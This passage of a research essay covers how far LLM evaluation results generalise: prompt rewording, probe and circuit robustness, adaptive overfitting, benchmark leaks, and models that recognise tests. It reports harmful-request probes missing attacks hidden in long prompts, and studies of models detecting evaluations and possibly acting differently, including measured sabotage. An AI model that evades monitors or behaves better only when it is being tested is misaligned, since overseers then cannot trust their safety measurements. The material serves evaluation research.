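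With 5,000 questions and the same proportions, the interval runs from a loss of 0.2 to 1.8, so the model now passes. The difference is also statistically significant, but a real change can be too small to matter. *NOLLI* found small but significant differences for four of its twelve models. Their accuracy on 900 matched puzzles differed significantly between English and Korean, but by at most 4.8 points, well inside the 10-point margin.

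A model can also fail the same test. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compares systems on 635 rules with a margin of 5 points. A system based on GPT-5.3-chat passed as equivalent to GPT-5.2, but the best system based on GPT-4.1 failed and would have needed a margin of 12 points to pass.

If people disagree about the margin, the tester can report the smallest one the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. In the example with 1,000 questions, this margin is 2.7 points. Readers can then decide whether that is small enough.

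The tester can work out the number of questions in advance. If rewording really has no net effect, the measured change stays within 1.282 standard errors of zero 80% of the time. The interval extends another 1.645 standard errors, so the margin has to be at least 2.93 standard errors. For an 80% chance of passing, this gives

n ≈ 8.56 × d / m²

where d is the share of questions whose result changes and m is the margin. With d = 0.11 and m = 0.02, the tester needs about 2,350 questions. If the true loss is 1 point, only 1 point of the margin is left, and the number rises to about 6,800. Without pairing, a model with 70% accuracy would need about 9,000 questions in each set even if there were no true change.

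*Certifying Compressed Language Models* has a similar formula, with 6.18 in place of 8.56. The number is smaller because the formula uses 0.842 standard errors instead of 1.282. The measured change stays within 0.842 standard errors only 60% of the time, so the paper's sample sizes give a 60% chance of passing instead of the stated 80%. Its main example compares two methods of compressing the same model on 1,000 GSM8K problems. Accuracy differed by 0.58 points, but 17.66% of the results changed, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. The paper gives 2,730 problems as the sample size for certifying a margin of 2 points. An 80% chance of passing would take about 3,780.

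### How much does ordinary rewording matter?

Romanou and colleagues tested several kinds of small prompt change on eight models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. For each kind, they recorded how much accuracy fell under the most harmful version and averaged the drop over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

Typos, spacing errors and similar changes to words lowered every model's score by between 6.5 and 9.4 percentage points. With paraphrases, seven of the eight models lost at most 1.2 points, while GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7. Quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt lowered GPT-5's score by 0.8 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 21.6.

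The low figures for paraphrases may understate sensitivity, because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made them clearer than what people type. Other figures may be too high, because each test ran only once and picking the worst of several results makes some random variation look like sensitivity.

A single change also altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. This includes swaps between two adjacent models, so it doesn't mean most leaderboards are worthless. Word splitting left the order mostly intact, while quotation marks and line breaks changed it much more.

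Rewording the judge's instructions can change a ranking even when the models' answers stay the same. Subasic and colleagues had judges rank four models using five wordings of the same instructions. When judges checked answers to reading questions, models changed places in 43.3% of comparisons. GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third, and a Qwen model from first to fourth. On one set of everyday conversations, the ranking never changed.

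That is surprising, because the judges' individual ratings were less consistent for open-ended conversations than for the correctness of answers. The models probably differed more in quality on the conversations, so even noisy ratings put them in the right order. Subasic and colleagues used 100 examples per task and averaged over three groups, but they give no noise floor for the rankings, so it is unclear how often four closely matched models would have changed places by chance.

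### Sometimes the scoring is to blame

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from the way researchers score the answers. They tested seven models with 12 templates. On the ARC Challenge science questions, a common automatic method compares the probabilities that the model gives to the answer options, without having it write a reply. With this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemma-2 wrote out its answers and a judge compared them with the correct ones, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper gives the range in that case as 17 points, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation and is probably a misprint for 1.7.)

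Strict rules for extracting final answers from written replies can cause similar trouble. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changing the rule raised one model's GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same replies. That is one model on one task, but the effect was larger than that of any compression method in the paper. Good rules avoid the problem. Hua and colleagues found that a program that recognizes equivalent formulas gave results about as stable as the judge's on a set of competition maths problems.

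The rating scale also affects the result. In JudgeSense, rewording lowered agreement on coherence by 18.1 percentage points, averaged over judges. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the five ratings into "high" and "low", the drop shrank to 7.4 points, because many of the changes had been between adjacent ratings.

Scoring doesn't explain everything, though. Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 300 questions, each asked with all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answer was right with some templates and wrong with others. This share was 48% for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Hua and colleagues take these results to show that templates hardly matter. That is fair for average accuracy, where the changes mostly cancel out, but the template may still determine whether a user who asks one question gets the right answer.

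Romanou and colleagues' results probably reflect both scoring failures and real changes in the models' answers. They asked models to reply with the letter of an answer, and extra quotation marks in a prompt might lead a model to write something that the scoring program couldn't read. A typo is less likely to have that effect, so the 6.5 to 9.4 points lost to changes in words are harder to blame on scoring. A tester can check by saving all replies and scoring them a second way, without running the tested model again.

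### From the tested families to new ones

If a model passes an equivalence test on five templates with randomly drawn questions, the result also applies, on average, to new questions in those five templates. It applies to a sixth template only if the five are a fair sample of the templates people use.

If a tester draws f families at random and the model passes on all of them, the 95% upper bound on the share of families where it fails is 1 − 0.05^(1/f), the same formula as for single prompts. Most experiments have very few families. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), for instance, tests judges with three small changes to the prompt: typos, line breaks and synonyms. It treats a prompt with a new structure as a new instrument that needs its own test. The table shows what the numbers of prompts or templates in these studies could support if they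 were random samples and the model had passed on all of them:

| Study | Number of families | Upper bound on the share of failing families |
|---|---|---|
| *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* | 3 kinds of change | 63% |
| Bellibatlu and colleagues | 5 templates per task | 45% |
| Subasic and colleagues | 5 wordings per judge | 45% |
| Hua and colleagues | 12 templates | 22% |
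| Du and colleagues | 20 prompts per task | 14% |
| Kostiuk and Enevoldsen | About 40 prompts per task | 7% |

Even these bounds are generous, because none of the studies randomly sampled its prompt families from prompts in use. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe their templates as "a fixed set, not a sample". Hua and colleagues report that over 100 prompts gave much the same results on ARC as their 12, which is reassuring, but GPT-4o had written the 12 by paraphrasing the original prompts. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen's 40 prompts came from three language models, and if each model has its own style, the effective number of families may be closer to three.

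The models under test can also form families. The first version of JudgeSense used three judges from one company and concluded that the task mattered more than the choice of judge. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew that claim after testing 25 judges from eight companies and finding that task and judge mattered about equally. When they treated judges from the same company as related, the evidence that rewording causes a loss of more than 2 percentage points held up for two of the four tasks, but it would have held up for all four had they counted the 25 judges as independent.

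To bring the upper bound below 5%, a tester needs 59 randomly chosen families without a failure. A company could get them by randomly drawing 59 customers who write their own templates and testing enough questions in each template to decide whether it passes. Adding more questions to the same five templates would narrow the interval for each one, but the bound on new templates would stay at 45%.

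## Do findings about a model's internals survive a change of prompts?

A model that answers 1,000 questions correctly might fail on the next one. Researchers who look inside a model hope to learn how it arrives at its answers, which should help them predict how it will answer other questions. But most of their findings start from a finite list of prompts and can depend on that list as much as a test score does.

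Many of these findings concern probes or circuits. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to predict something about the prompt or reply, such as whether a request is harmful. A circuit is a subset of the model's components, such as attention heads and the connections between them, that supposedly performs a particular task.

### Fitting a probe

To build a probe for harmful requests, a researcher labels a set of prompts as harmful or harmless, runs the model on them and saves the vector x at every token from one layer, usually near the middle. For the simplest kind of probe, a program then looks for weights w and a number b that make

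score = (average of w · x over the prompt's tokens) + b

high for the harmful prompts and low for the others. In use, a score above some threshold raises an alarm.

The program accepts any w that separates the examples. If most of the harmful examples are also rude, w may partly detect rudeness. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an early case in which Azaria and Mitchell trained probes in 2023 to tell true statements from false ones, and Levinstein and Herrmann later showed that such probes fail on simple negations. The probes may have learned some other feature that correlated with truth in the training data.

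### A short request in a very long prompt

Google DeepMind ran into a related problem with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained most of their probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then tested the probes on harmful requests inserted into prompts full of code. The harmless long prompts in the test averaged over 900,000 tokens.

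| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| The same, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Highest average in any short window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
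| Sum of 20 single-token maxima | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 20.9% |

Averaging explains the first row. Suppose each token of a 100-token harmful request scores +4 and each token of ordinary code scores −1. The request alone averages 4. With 900,000 tokens of code around it, the average falls to about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for code alone.

The design that Kramár and colleagues selected computes a weighted average for every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest, so the surrounding code can't dilute the request. But every additional window is another chance for a false alarm. If a harmless prompt had 900,000 windows, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the probe would flag that prompt 59% of the time. The last row of the table shows a probe with this problem.

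Kramár and colleagues chose their design by comparing 13 probes on the test data, so the 3.0% may be slightly optimistic, though hardly by enough to matter next to 99.1%. Training on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute. Neither repair helped much with conversations that become harmful over several turns. The selected probe still missed about a quarter of these, even though its training data included such conversations.

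The same problem can also affect methods that don't use activations. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model that read the prompts as text, missed 11% of the short attacks and 55% of the long ones.

### The information is there, but in another direction

A better way of combining tokens can't help if the activations relate differently to the label on new prompts. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answer is right. They kept the test questions fixed and made the training data less and less similar to them.

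Their measure ranks answers by estimated reliability and checks how well the average quality rises as the least reliable ones are thrown out. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0. For short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the probe that held up best under the larger shifts scored as follows:

| Training data | Probe | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.57 |
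| Several other datasets, some with the same task | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset with the same task | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets with a different task | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| One dataset with a different task | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The last column ranks answers by the probability the model gave to its own answer. This ranking needs no training, so a change of training data can't affect it. The probe did better than this ranking only when its training questions came from the same dataset as the test.

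Probes trained and tested within each dataset still worked well, so the activations did contain information about correctness. As a toy example, suppose the activations on trivia questions are (1, 0) for right answers and (−1, 0) for wrong ones, and on summaries they are (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe trained on trivia can learn the weights (1, 0), which give every summary a score of 0. A probe trained on summaries can learn (0, 1), which separate right summaries from wrong ones perfectly. Training on both would give weights such as (1, 1), which work for both tasks but may fail on a third.

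Some choices that mattered greatly after the shift made little difference to scores on familiar data. Averaged over two models, a probe that used only the last token of the reply scored 0.57 on familiar data, and one that averaged all the reply's tokens scored 0.58. When the training data came from a different task, the scores were 0.09 and 0.25. Testing only on familiar data would have given a developer almost no reason to choose the better probe.

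The size of the drop also depends on how researchers decide which answers are right. Stacey and colleagues mainly used an automatic measure of factual consistency. When GPT-5 judged the answers instead, the best probe's score fell from 0.68 to 0.45–0.48 on different tasks, a smaller drop than in the table.

They also tried a repair that relies less on the probe the further a question's activations are from the training data. On short answers from Llama, this scored 0.66 on familiar data and 0.57 under the larger shifts, the latter being the same as using the answer's probability alone. The method therefore works by ignoring the probe when the probe is unreliable. On long answers, the probability is no better than chance, so using it in place of the probe could not help.

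*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) suggests that a deception probe's training activations may already contain the direction it needs to work on new datasets. In the paper's experiments, restricting the probe to a few of the main directions in those activations made it nearly as good on new datasets as a probe trained on them. An ordinary probe gave the most weight to directions that seemed to encode surface features of its training source.

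Choosing which directions to keep is the hard part. When a language model chose them by reading examples, its choices closed 78% of the gap on one dataset but only 25% on another.

### A frozen probe that kept its advantage

*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) reports a better result on a much narrower task. Each prompt contains eight pairs of a noun and an action word, then 64 random tokens, then a question about which action goes with one of the nouns. A probe reads the answer from the activations at the last token. Each answer is scored by the probe's confidence, with a positive sign if the probe's answer matches the model's and a negative sign if it doesn't.

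Ravulapalli and colleagues then froze the probe and changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of distraction. Under each shift, the score separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's own confidence did, on all six models tested. On average, its chance of ranking a random right answer above a random wrong one was 10.0 percentage points higher (95% interval 6.5 to 13.6). With two shifts at once, the advantage remained on five of the six models. The exception, OLMoE-1B-7B, also had the smallest advantage before the shift.

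These figures don't show that the probe was as accurate as before, because its advantage can persist while both methods get worse. The model's confidence is also fairly easy to beat. Without a shift, the probe's advantage over the entropy of the model's output probabilities, another simple measure, was only 0.025, and the interval included zero.

Still, the contrast with Stacey and colleagues' results makes sense, because Ravulapalli and colleagues changed the words and the distraction but kept the same task. Stacey and colleagues mostly tested probes on a new dataset or task. A probe's success under one kind of shift is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed under the other.

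### What "faithful" means for a circuit

A standard circuit task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should continue with "Mary". To find a circuit, researchers estimate how much each connection in the model contributes to the right answer on each prompt. They average these estimates over the prompts and keep the connections with the highest averages, for example the top 5%.

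They then run the model with only those connections working normally. The others carry activations from a counterfactual prompt, one with a different right answer. Let m be the score of the right answer minus that of the counterfactual one. Then

faithfulness = (m of the circuit − m of the empty circuit) / (m of the full model − m of the empty circuit)

where the empty circuit has every connection replaced. If m is 3 for the full model, −2 for the empty circuit and 2 for the circuit, faithfulness is 4/5, or 0.8.

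A circuit's faithfulness score depends on what replaces the removed parts of the network. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, scored the same twelve circuits in two ways. All twelve scored at least 0.91 with activation patching, but their scores ranged from 0.24 to 1.00 with hard ablation. A faithfulness score therefore applies to a circuit only for a particular set of prompts and replacement method.

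### Testing a circuit on variants of its task

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) changed the prompts while keeping the task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for instance with three people instead of two or letters instead of names. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit, then tested that circuit on 200 prompts from another variant of the same task.

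To decide whether circuit i transfers to variant j, they computed

shortfall = faithfulness of circuit j on variant j − faithfulness of circuit i on variant j

Both terms use the same test prompts, so a variant that is hard for every circuit doesn't count as a failure to transfer. The shortfall also had to exceed a noise floor, estimated by repeatedly resampling the 200 test prompts. Its median was 5.6 percentage points, and its highest value was 21.9.

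| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the person who receives something | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred both ways. But 101 of the 136 pairs came from the box task, and circuits for repeated sequences always transferred, so the overall share is weak evidence about circuits in general.

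When circuits transfer in only one direction, one circuit may contain what the other needs. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on sums of three numbers also worked for sums of two, but the circuit found on sums of two did not work for sums of three. A researcher who had started with the longer sums would have concluded that the circuit was robust.

The noise floors account for the choice of test prompts but not for the choice of the 600 prompts used to find each circuit. Another 600 prompts from the same variant might give a different circuit with a different score, which could explain some of the smaller failures. Finding a second circuit for each variant and measuring its shortfall would show whether it does.

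Comparing the circuits' connections cannot replace testing the circuits. The median overlap in connections was nearly the same for pairs that transferred both ways (0.54) and pairs that transferred only one way (0.55). *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) criticizes earlier work for finding structural differences between circuits without testing whether the circuits also differ in function.

Finding a circuit from more varied prompts helps, but it can make the circuit a worse explanation of the model. Rai and colleagues found one circuit from an equal mixture of additions and box questions, and it scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit found from additions alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found from box questions alone scored only 0.12 on addition. Nearly all of the mixed circuit's connections were also in one or both of these separate circuits. A high score on varied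 prompts therefore doesn't show that the model uses one mechanism for all of them, and a new kind of prompt may need a part that the circuit lacks.

### What Certified Circuits certify

Since a circuit depends on the examples used to find it, one can ask how much it would change if a few of them were different. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee about this. Their method works with any algorithm for finding circuits:

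1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability 0.6 and find a circuit from the rest.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component is in the circuit.
3. Include a component if its true share of the votes is above 95%, with 99.9% confidence, and exclude it if the share is below 5%.
4. Abstain on the remaining components, which also leaves them out of the final circuit.

These are the default settings for image classifiers. The paper's theorem says that the decisions on included and excluded components stay the same if anyone adds, removes or replaces up to r examples, where

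r = log(1.5 − 0.95) / log 0.6, rounded down

which gives r = 1. The reasoning is the same as for a safety detector that averages over randomly masked prompts. With probability 0.6, step 1 deletes a replaced example, and then the replacement makes no difference. One replacement can therefore lower a component's share of the votes by at most 0.4, from 0.95 to 0.55.

But 0.55 is only a majority, and the method's own rule requires 0.95 to include a component, so the edited dataset could lead to an abstention. Suppose an algorithm includes a component unless the dataset contains one specific picture. Without the picture, the component gets 100% of the votes. With the picture swapped in, the component gets 60% and drops out of the circuit. The formula therefore guarantees only that one edit can't reverse a majority vote, which is weaker than the theorem's claim that the circuit stays the same.

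Anani and colleagues report radii of up to 59 for larger datasets. By the same formula, a radius of 59 requires deleting more than 98.8% of the examples each time, whatever the voting threshold. This is feasible only if the algorithm can find a circuit from the few examples that remain.

The guarantee covers edits to the dataset used to find the circuit, but not how the circuit behaves on new inputs. Anani and colleagues tested this experimentally, using circuits found on ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, the certified circuits reached 94% accuracy, compared with 60% for ordinary circuits and 7% for the full model.

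These accuracies don't measure faithfulness. If the full model is right on 7% of the images and the circuits are right on 94%, the two can give the same answer on at most 13%. Each circuit was also tested only on images of the class it was meant to recognize, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100% on crocodiles. The experiment shows that the certified circuits are good at producing the right label on unusual photographs, but they are mostly wrong as an account of what the full model does with those photographs.

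### Simplified models look better on familiar data

The same problem affects surrogates. Andric's surrogates are copies of the original blocks, so they could hardly diverge on new prompts, but people usually want a surrogate that is simpler than the original. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024, first released in 2023) tested whether simpler surrogates diverge from the original model on new prompts.

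One study trained small transformers to close brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. It then simplified the vectors that determine attention in the second layer, keeping only the four dimensions that captured most of their variation across a sample of training strings. On new strings with familiar patterns of opening and closing, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still nearly always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

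The discarded dimensions varied little on the sample, but the model needed them for unfamiliar strings. Friedman and colleagues found that the simplified vectors captured coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but missed finer ones.

A simplification can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Forcing the second layer to attend to a single token produced a model that matched the original except on strings nested more than 10 deep, where it was slightly more accurate. This simplification wasn't fitted to any sample of prompts, so avoiding fitted simplifications doesn't remove the risk of being misled.

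Models trained to complete Java code showed a similar gap on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head lowered agreement on such names to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for another language. Java code with deeper nesting showed no visible gap, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

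### Predicting what a model will do on unfamiliar strings

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, ask whether activations on familiar data can reveal something that outputs on the same data can't. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. One possible rule is to accept strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and another is to accept strings whose brackets nest properly. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so only a model's response to an unseen string such as "())(", which has equal numbers but doesn't nest, shows which rule it has learned.

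All 270 models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, so tests on those strings could hardly distinguish them. On strings like "())(", some followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A few single-layer models based their answers on the first bracket alone, which they didn't do on familiar strings.

Li and colleagues used only familiar strings to look for attention heads that distinguish positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones from other positions. Models with at least one such head usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. This was true among two-layer models and among three-layer models, so depth alone doesn't explain it.

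The heads didn't always cause the behaviour they predicted. When Li and colleagues replaced all attention with a plain average, models with one type of head got worse at the nesting rule, but models with the other type got better. A quarter of the second type of head also switched to the opposite pattern on unfamiliar strings.

When an experiment switches off a component and measures the damage, a component that seems unimportant on the test prompts may matter a great deal on others. Replacing the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were weakly correlated (0.24).

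### When internals widen the evidence

A probe's miss rate is a failure rate, so a bound based on short prompts no longer applies if the prompts become a hundred times longer. The same is true of a circuit's faithfulness or a surrogate's error when researchers have only measured it on a sample.

Li and colleagues learned more from familiar prompts than a test score could show, but they needed more than one model to do it. They worked out what the attention patterns meant by running many models on the unfamiliar strings, and they could check their predictions on held-out models. This replaces a sample of prompts with a sample of models, so any bound on how often the prediction fails applies to other models from the same training procedure. The developer of a single large language model has no such collection of models, and usually has no short list of rules the model might have learned.

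Even with only one model, a proof can extend a finding to inputs that nobody has run. Gross and colleagues proved accuracy guarantees for tiny transformers that find the largest number. If they had misunderstood how the transformers do this, their proof would have guaranteed a lower accuracy or nothing, but it would not have given a false guarantee.

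## When do test prompts stop representing real use?

A random sample of prompts represents the traffic it came from, but even a perfect sample can stop representing real use later. Developers may tune a model against the same test until the score mostly reflects the tuning, and the test questions may leak into its training data. Some models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Users change what they ask in response to the replies they get, and companies keep updating the software around the model.

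### Tuning against the same test

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no questions whose right answers came from coin tosses, so any model will be right on about half of new questions. If a developer tests 100 models that guess at random, the best one will typically score about 54%. The extra four points are luck from a single selection step, and a union bound can correct for them.

The developer can get a much higher score by using the results to build another model:

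1. Reverse the answers of every model that scored below 50%.
2. Answer each question the way most of the 100 models now answer it.

The new model scores about 60% on the test. After step 1, each model is right on slightly more than half of the test questions, about 51.3% on average, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. With 1,000 random models, the vote scores about 79%, although the best single model scores only about 55%. On new questions, the single models and the vote are all still right half the time.

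This is adaptive overfitting, in which later models depend on the test scores of earlier ones. For K models and n questions, a union bound at 95% confidence has a margin of about

√((3 + ln K) / (2n))

If the developer counts only the 101 submitted models, the margin is 6 percentage points, and the developer will wrongly report an accuracy of at least 54%. But K has to include every model that the developer could have built. Each of the 100 scores could have been above or below 50%, so there were about 2¹⁰⁰ possible final models, and the correct margin is 19 points.

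*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to limit the damage by restricting what the developer learns. The developer can use a training set freely, but only a program has access to the test set, or holdout. For each model, the program compares the scores on the two sets. If they are close, it reports only that they are close. If they are far apart, it returns the test score with random noise added. The random models above would score near 50% on both sets, so the developer would almost never learn which ones had been slightly lucky on the test set. The number of models the program can check grows exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as not too many of them overfit.

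Overfitting from ordinary reuse of a test set has often been mild. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and compared choosing the training settings on the test set with choosing them on separate data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, both methods chose equally good settings in 48% of runs. For 20 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the average gain from using the test set was smaller than the normal variation between runs, and the ranking of models hardly changed. But they drew the 30 settings in each run at random, without using earlier scores, so the experiment measures the effect of a single selection step, not the feedback loop in the example.

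A possible reason for the good record is that developers mostly react to clear new high scores, which reveal little about the test set. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that this protection weakens when a leaderboard has several criteria, because many more models can be the best at something. The test set size needed grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions when there is one criterion, but with the square root when there are enough criteria. Going from 100 submissions to a million triples the logarithm but multiplies the square root by 100.

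Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks by combining thousands of random rules for choosing which of two models should answer a prompt. When the leaderboard revealed only new overall records, the attacker came first on the test but not on held-out data in 49% of trials. This rose to 95% when the leaderboard revealed the results of every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on all tasks. These attacks were deliberate, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary development.

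### Certifying a prompt while improving it

Automatic prompt optimizers make the feedback loop routine. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that these tools use benchmark examples to search for better prompts, so the final prompt depends on the examples meant for evaluating it.

Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, use a reusable holdout to deal with this. Their guardrails are language models with a system prompt that tells them to block or allow a text. The aim is to keep the share of missed attacks below a chosen limit, at 90% confidence, while allowing as many harmless texts as possible. Another model repeatedly rewrites the system prompt, and each new version goes through three steps:

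1. Compute an upper bound on the missed-attack rate from training examples. If it is above the limit, reject the prompt without using the holdout.
2. Otherwise, compute the same kind of bound from the holdout. If the training bound is higher, reveal only the training bound.
3. If the training bound isn't higher, reveal a rounded result from the holdout and charge it to a budget. When the budget runs out, stop the search.

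This method certified a prompt in all 12 settings for prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model will process). Choosing from a fixed pool of 20 prompts with a union bound did so in only eight.

Jawad and colleagues also repeated one experiment on 50 random splits of the data, with a 20% limit on missed attacks. They obtained a certified prompt on 49 splits, and all 49 prompts stayed within the limit on the test attacks. They missed 9% on average, so the method is quite cautious. The splits came from the same pool of examples, so the 49 results aren't independent confirmations.

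### Test questions in the training data

If a model has already seen the test questions and their answers, it can score well from memory. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for such leaks by giving models five solved examples and one question from a benchmark, then letting them keep writing after they answered. Some then produced other questions and answers from the same benchmark that were not in the input.

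ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from Baidu, reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85% of the science questions in OpenBookQA. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. These figures count only exact copies, so the leaks may be more extensive.

When the researchers marked every reproduced question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among four models. The adjusted scores don't measure what the model could do without the leak. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.7% because 96.3% of the problems had leaked, but it might have solved many of them without the leak.

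Changing the tasks gives more information about ability. On 89 coding tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0% when the requirements or starting code were altered. Some of that drop could be because the altered tasks were harder. But on 9 of 63 tasks from another benchmark, the same model mentioned rules found only in the hidden tests, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

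A benchmark that replaces a leaked one can have its own flaws. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, because of contamination and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). It had also examined the 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about one in six of all the problems, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken too.

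New questions that stay private prevent this kind of leak. They don't prevent adaptive overfitting, for which a developer needs only the scores.

### Models that recognize tests

Suppose a model gives bad replies to 1% of ordinary prompts but never to prompts it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes every test prompt, a million of them will produce no failures, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate will be 0.0003%. That bound is correct for prompts that look like tests. Reweighting the results can't extend it to real use, because the sample contains no prompts that look like real use.

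In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The models rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 76% to 89% of the time, counting ties as half. The newest model in each company's family did best. But a poorly chosen set of questions could lower a model's result by up to 8 percentage points, and 11% of the variation in the ratings of real conversations came from which model had written the replies.

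Standard tests can be easy for a model to distinguish from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study at OpenAI, GPT-5.2 classified its own transcripts. It labelled 98.9–100% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The model's reasoning often mentioned the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

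Recognizing a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% and 26.8% of samples from two groups of alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as scheming or cheating, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. A model may also distinguish tests from real use without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, although the probes may only be detecting the prompts' format.

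The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. OpenAI reports that such recognition has already influenced the results of alignment tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. The paper also describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims should specify which kind of awareness was measured. A high recognition rate is a reason to doubt a test score, but it doesn't show how wrong the score is.

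### Testing on real conversations

One remedy is to make tests look more like real use. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes several attempts, including adding a test prompt to the end of a real agent's work and giving the tester real system prompts and tools. In one study of Gemini agents, more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to nearly zero. Because both changed at once, we can't tell how much of the reduction came from realism.

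Williams and colleagues build test prompts from real conversations. They take a random ChatGPT conversation with the previous model, cut it off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grader checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. GPT-5.2 classified these simulations as tests at rates within a factor of 2.6 of its rates for real traffic.

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts before looking at the production results. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, their forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. In the categories where they could compare simulation with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, simulation was right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts were right 54% of the time. But overall, simulation was no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same, partly because many rates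 barely changed.

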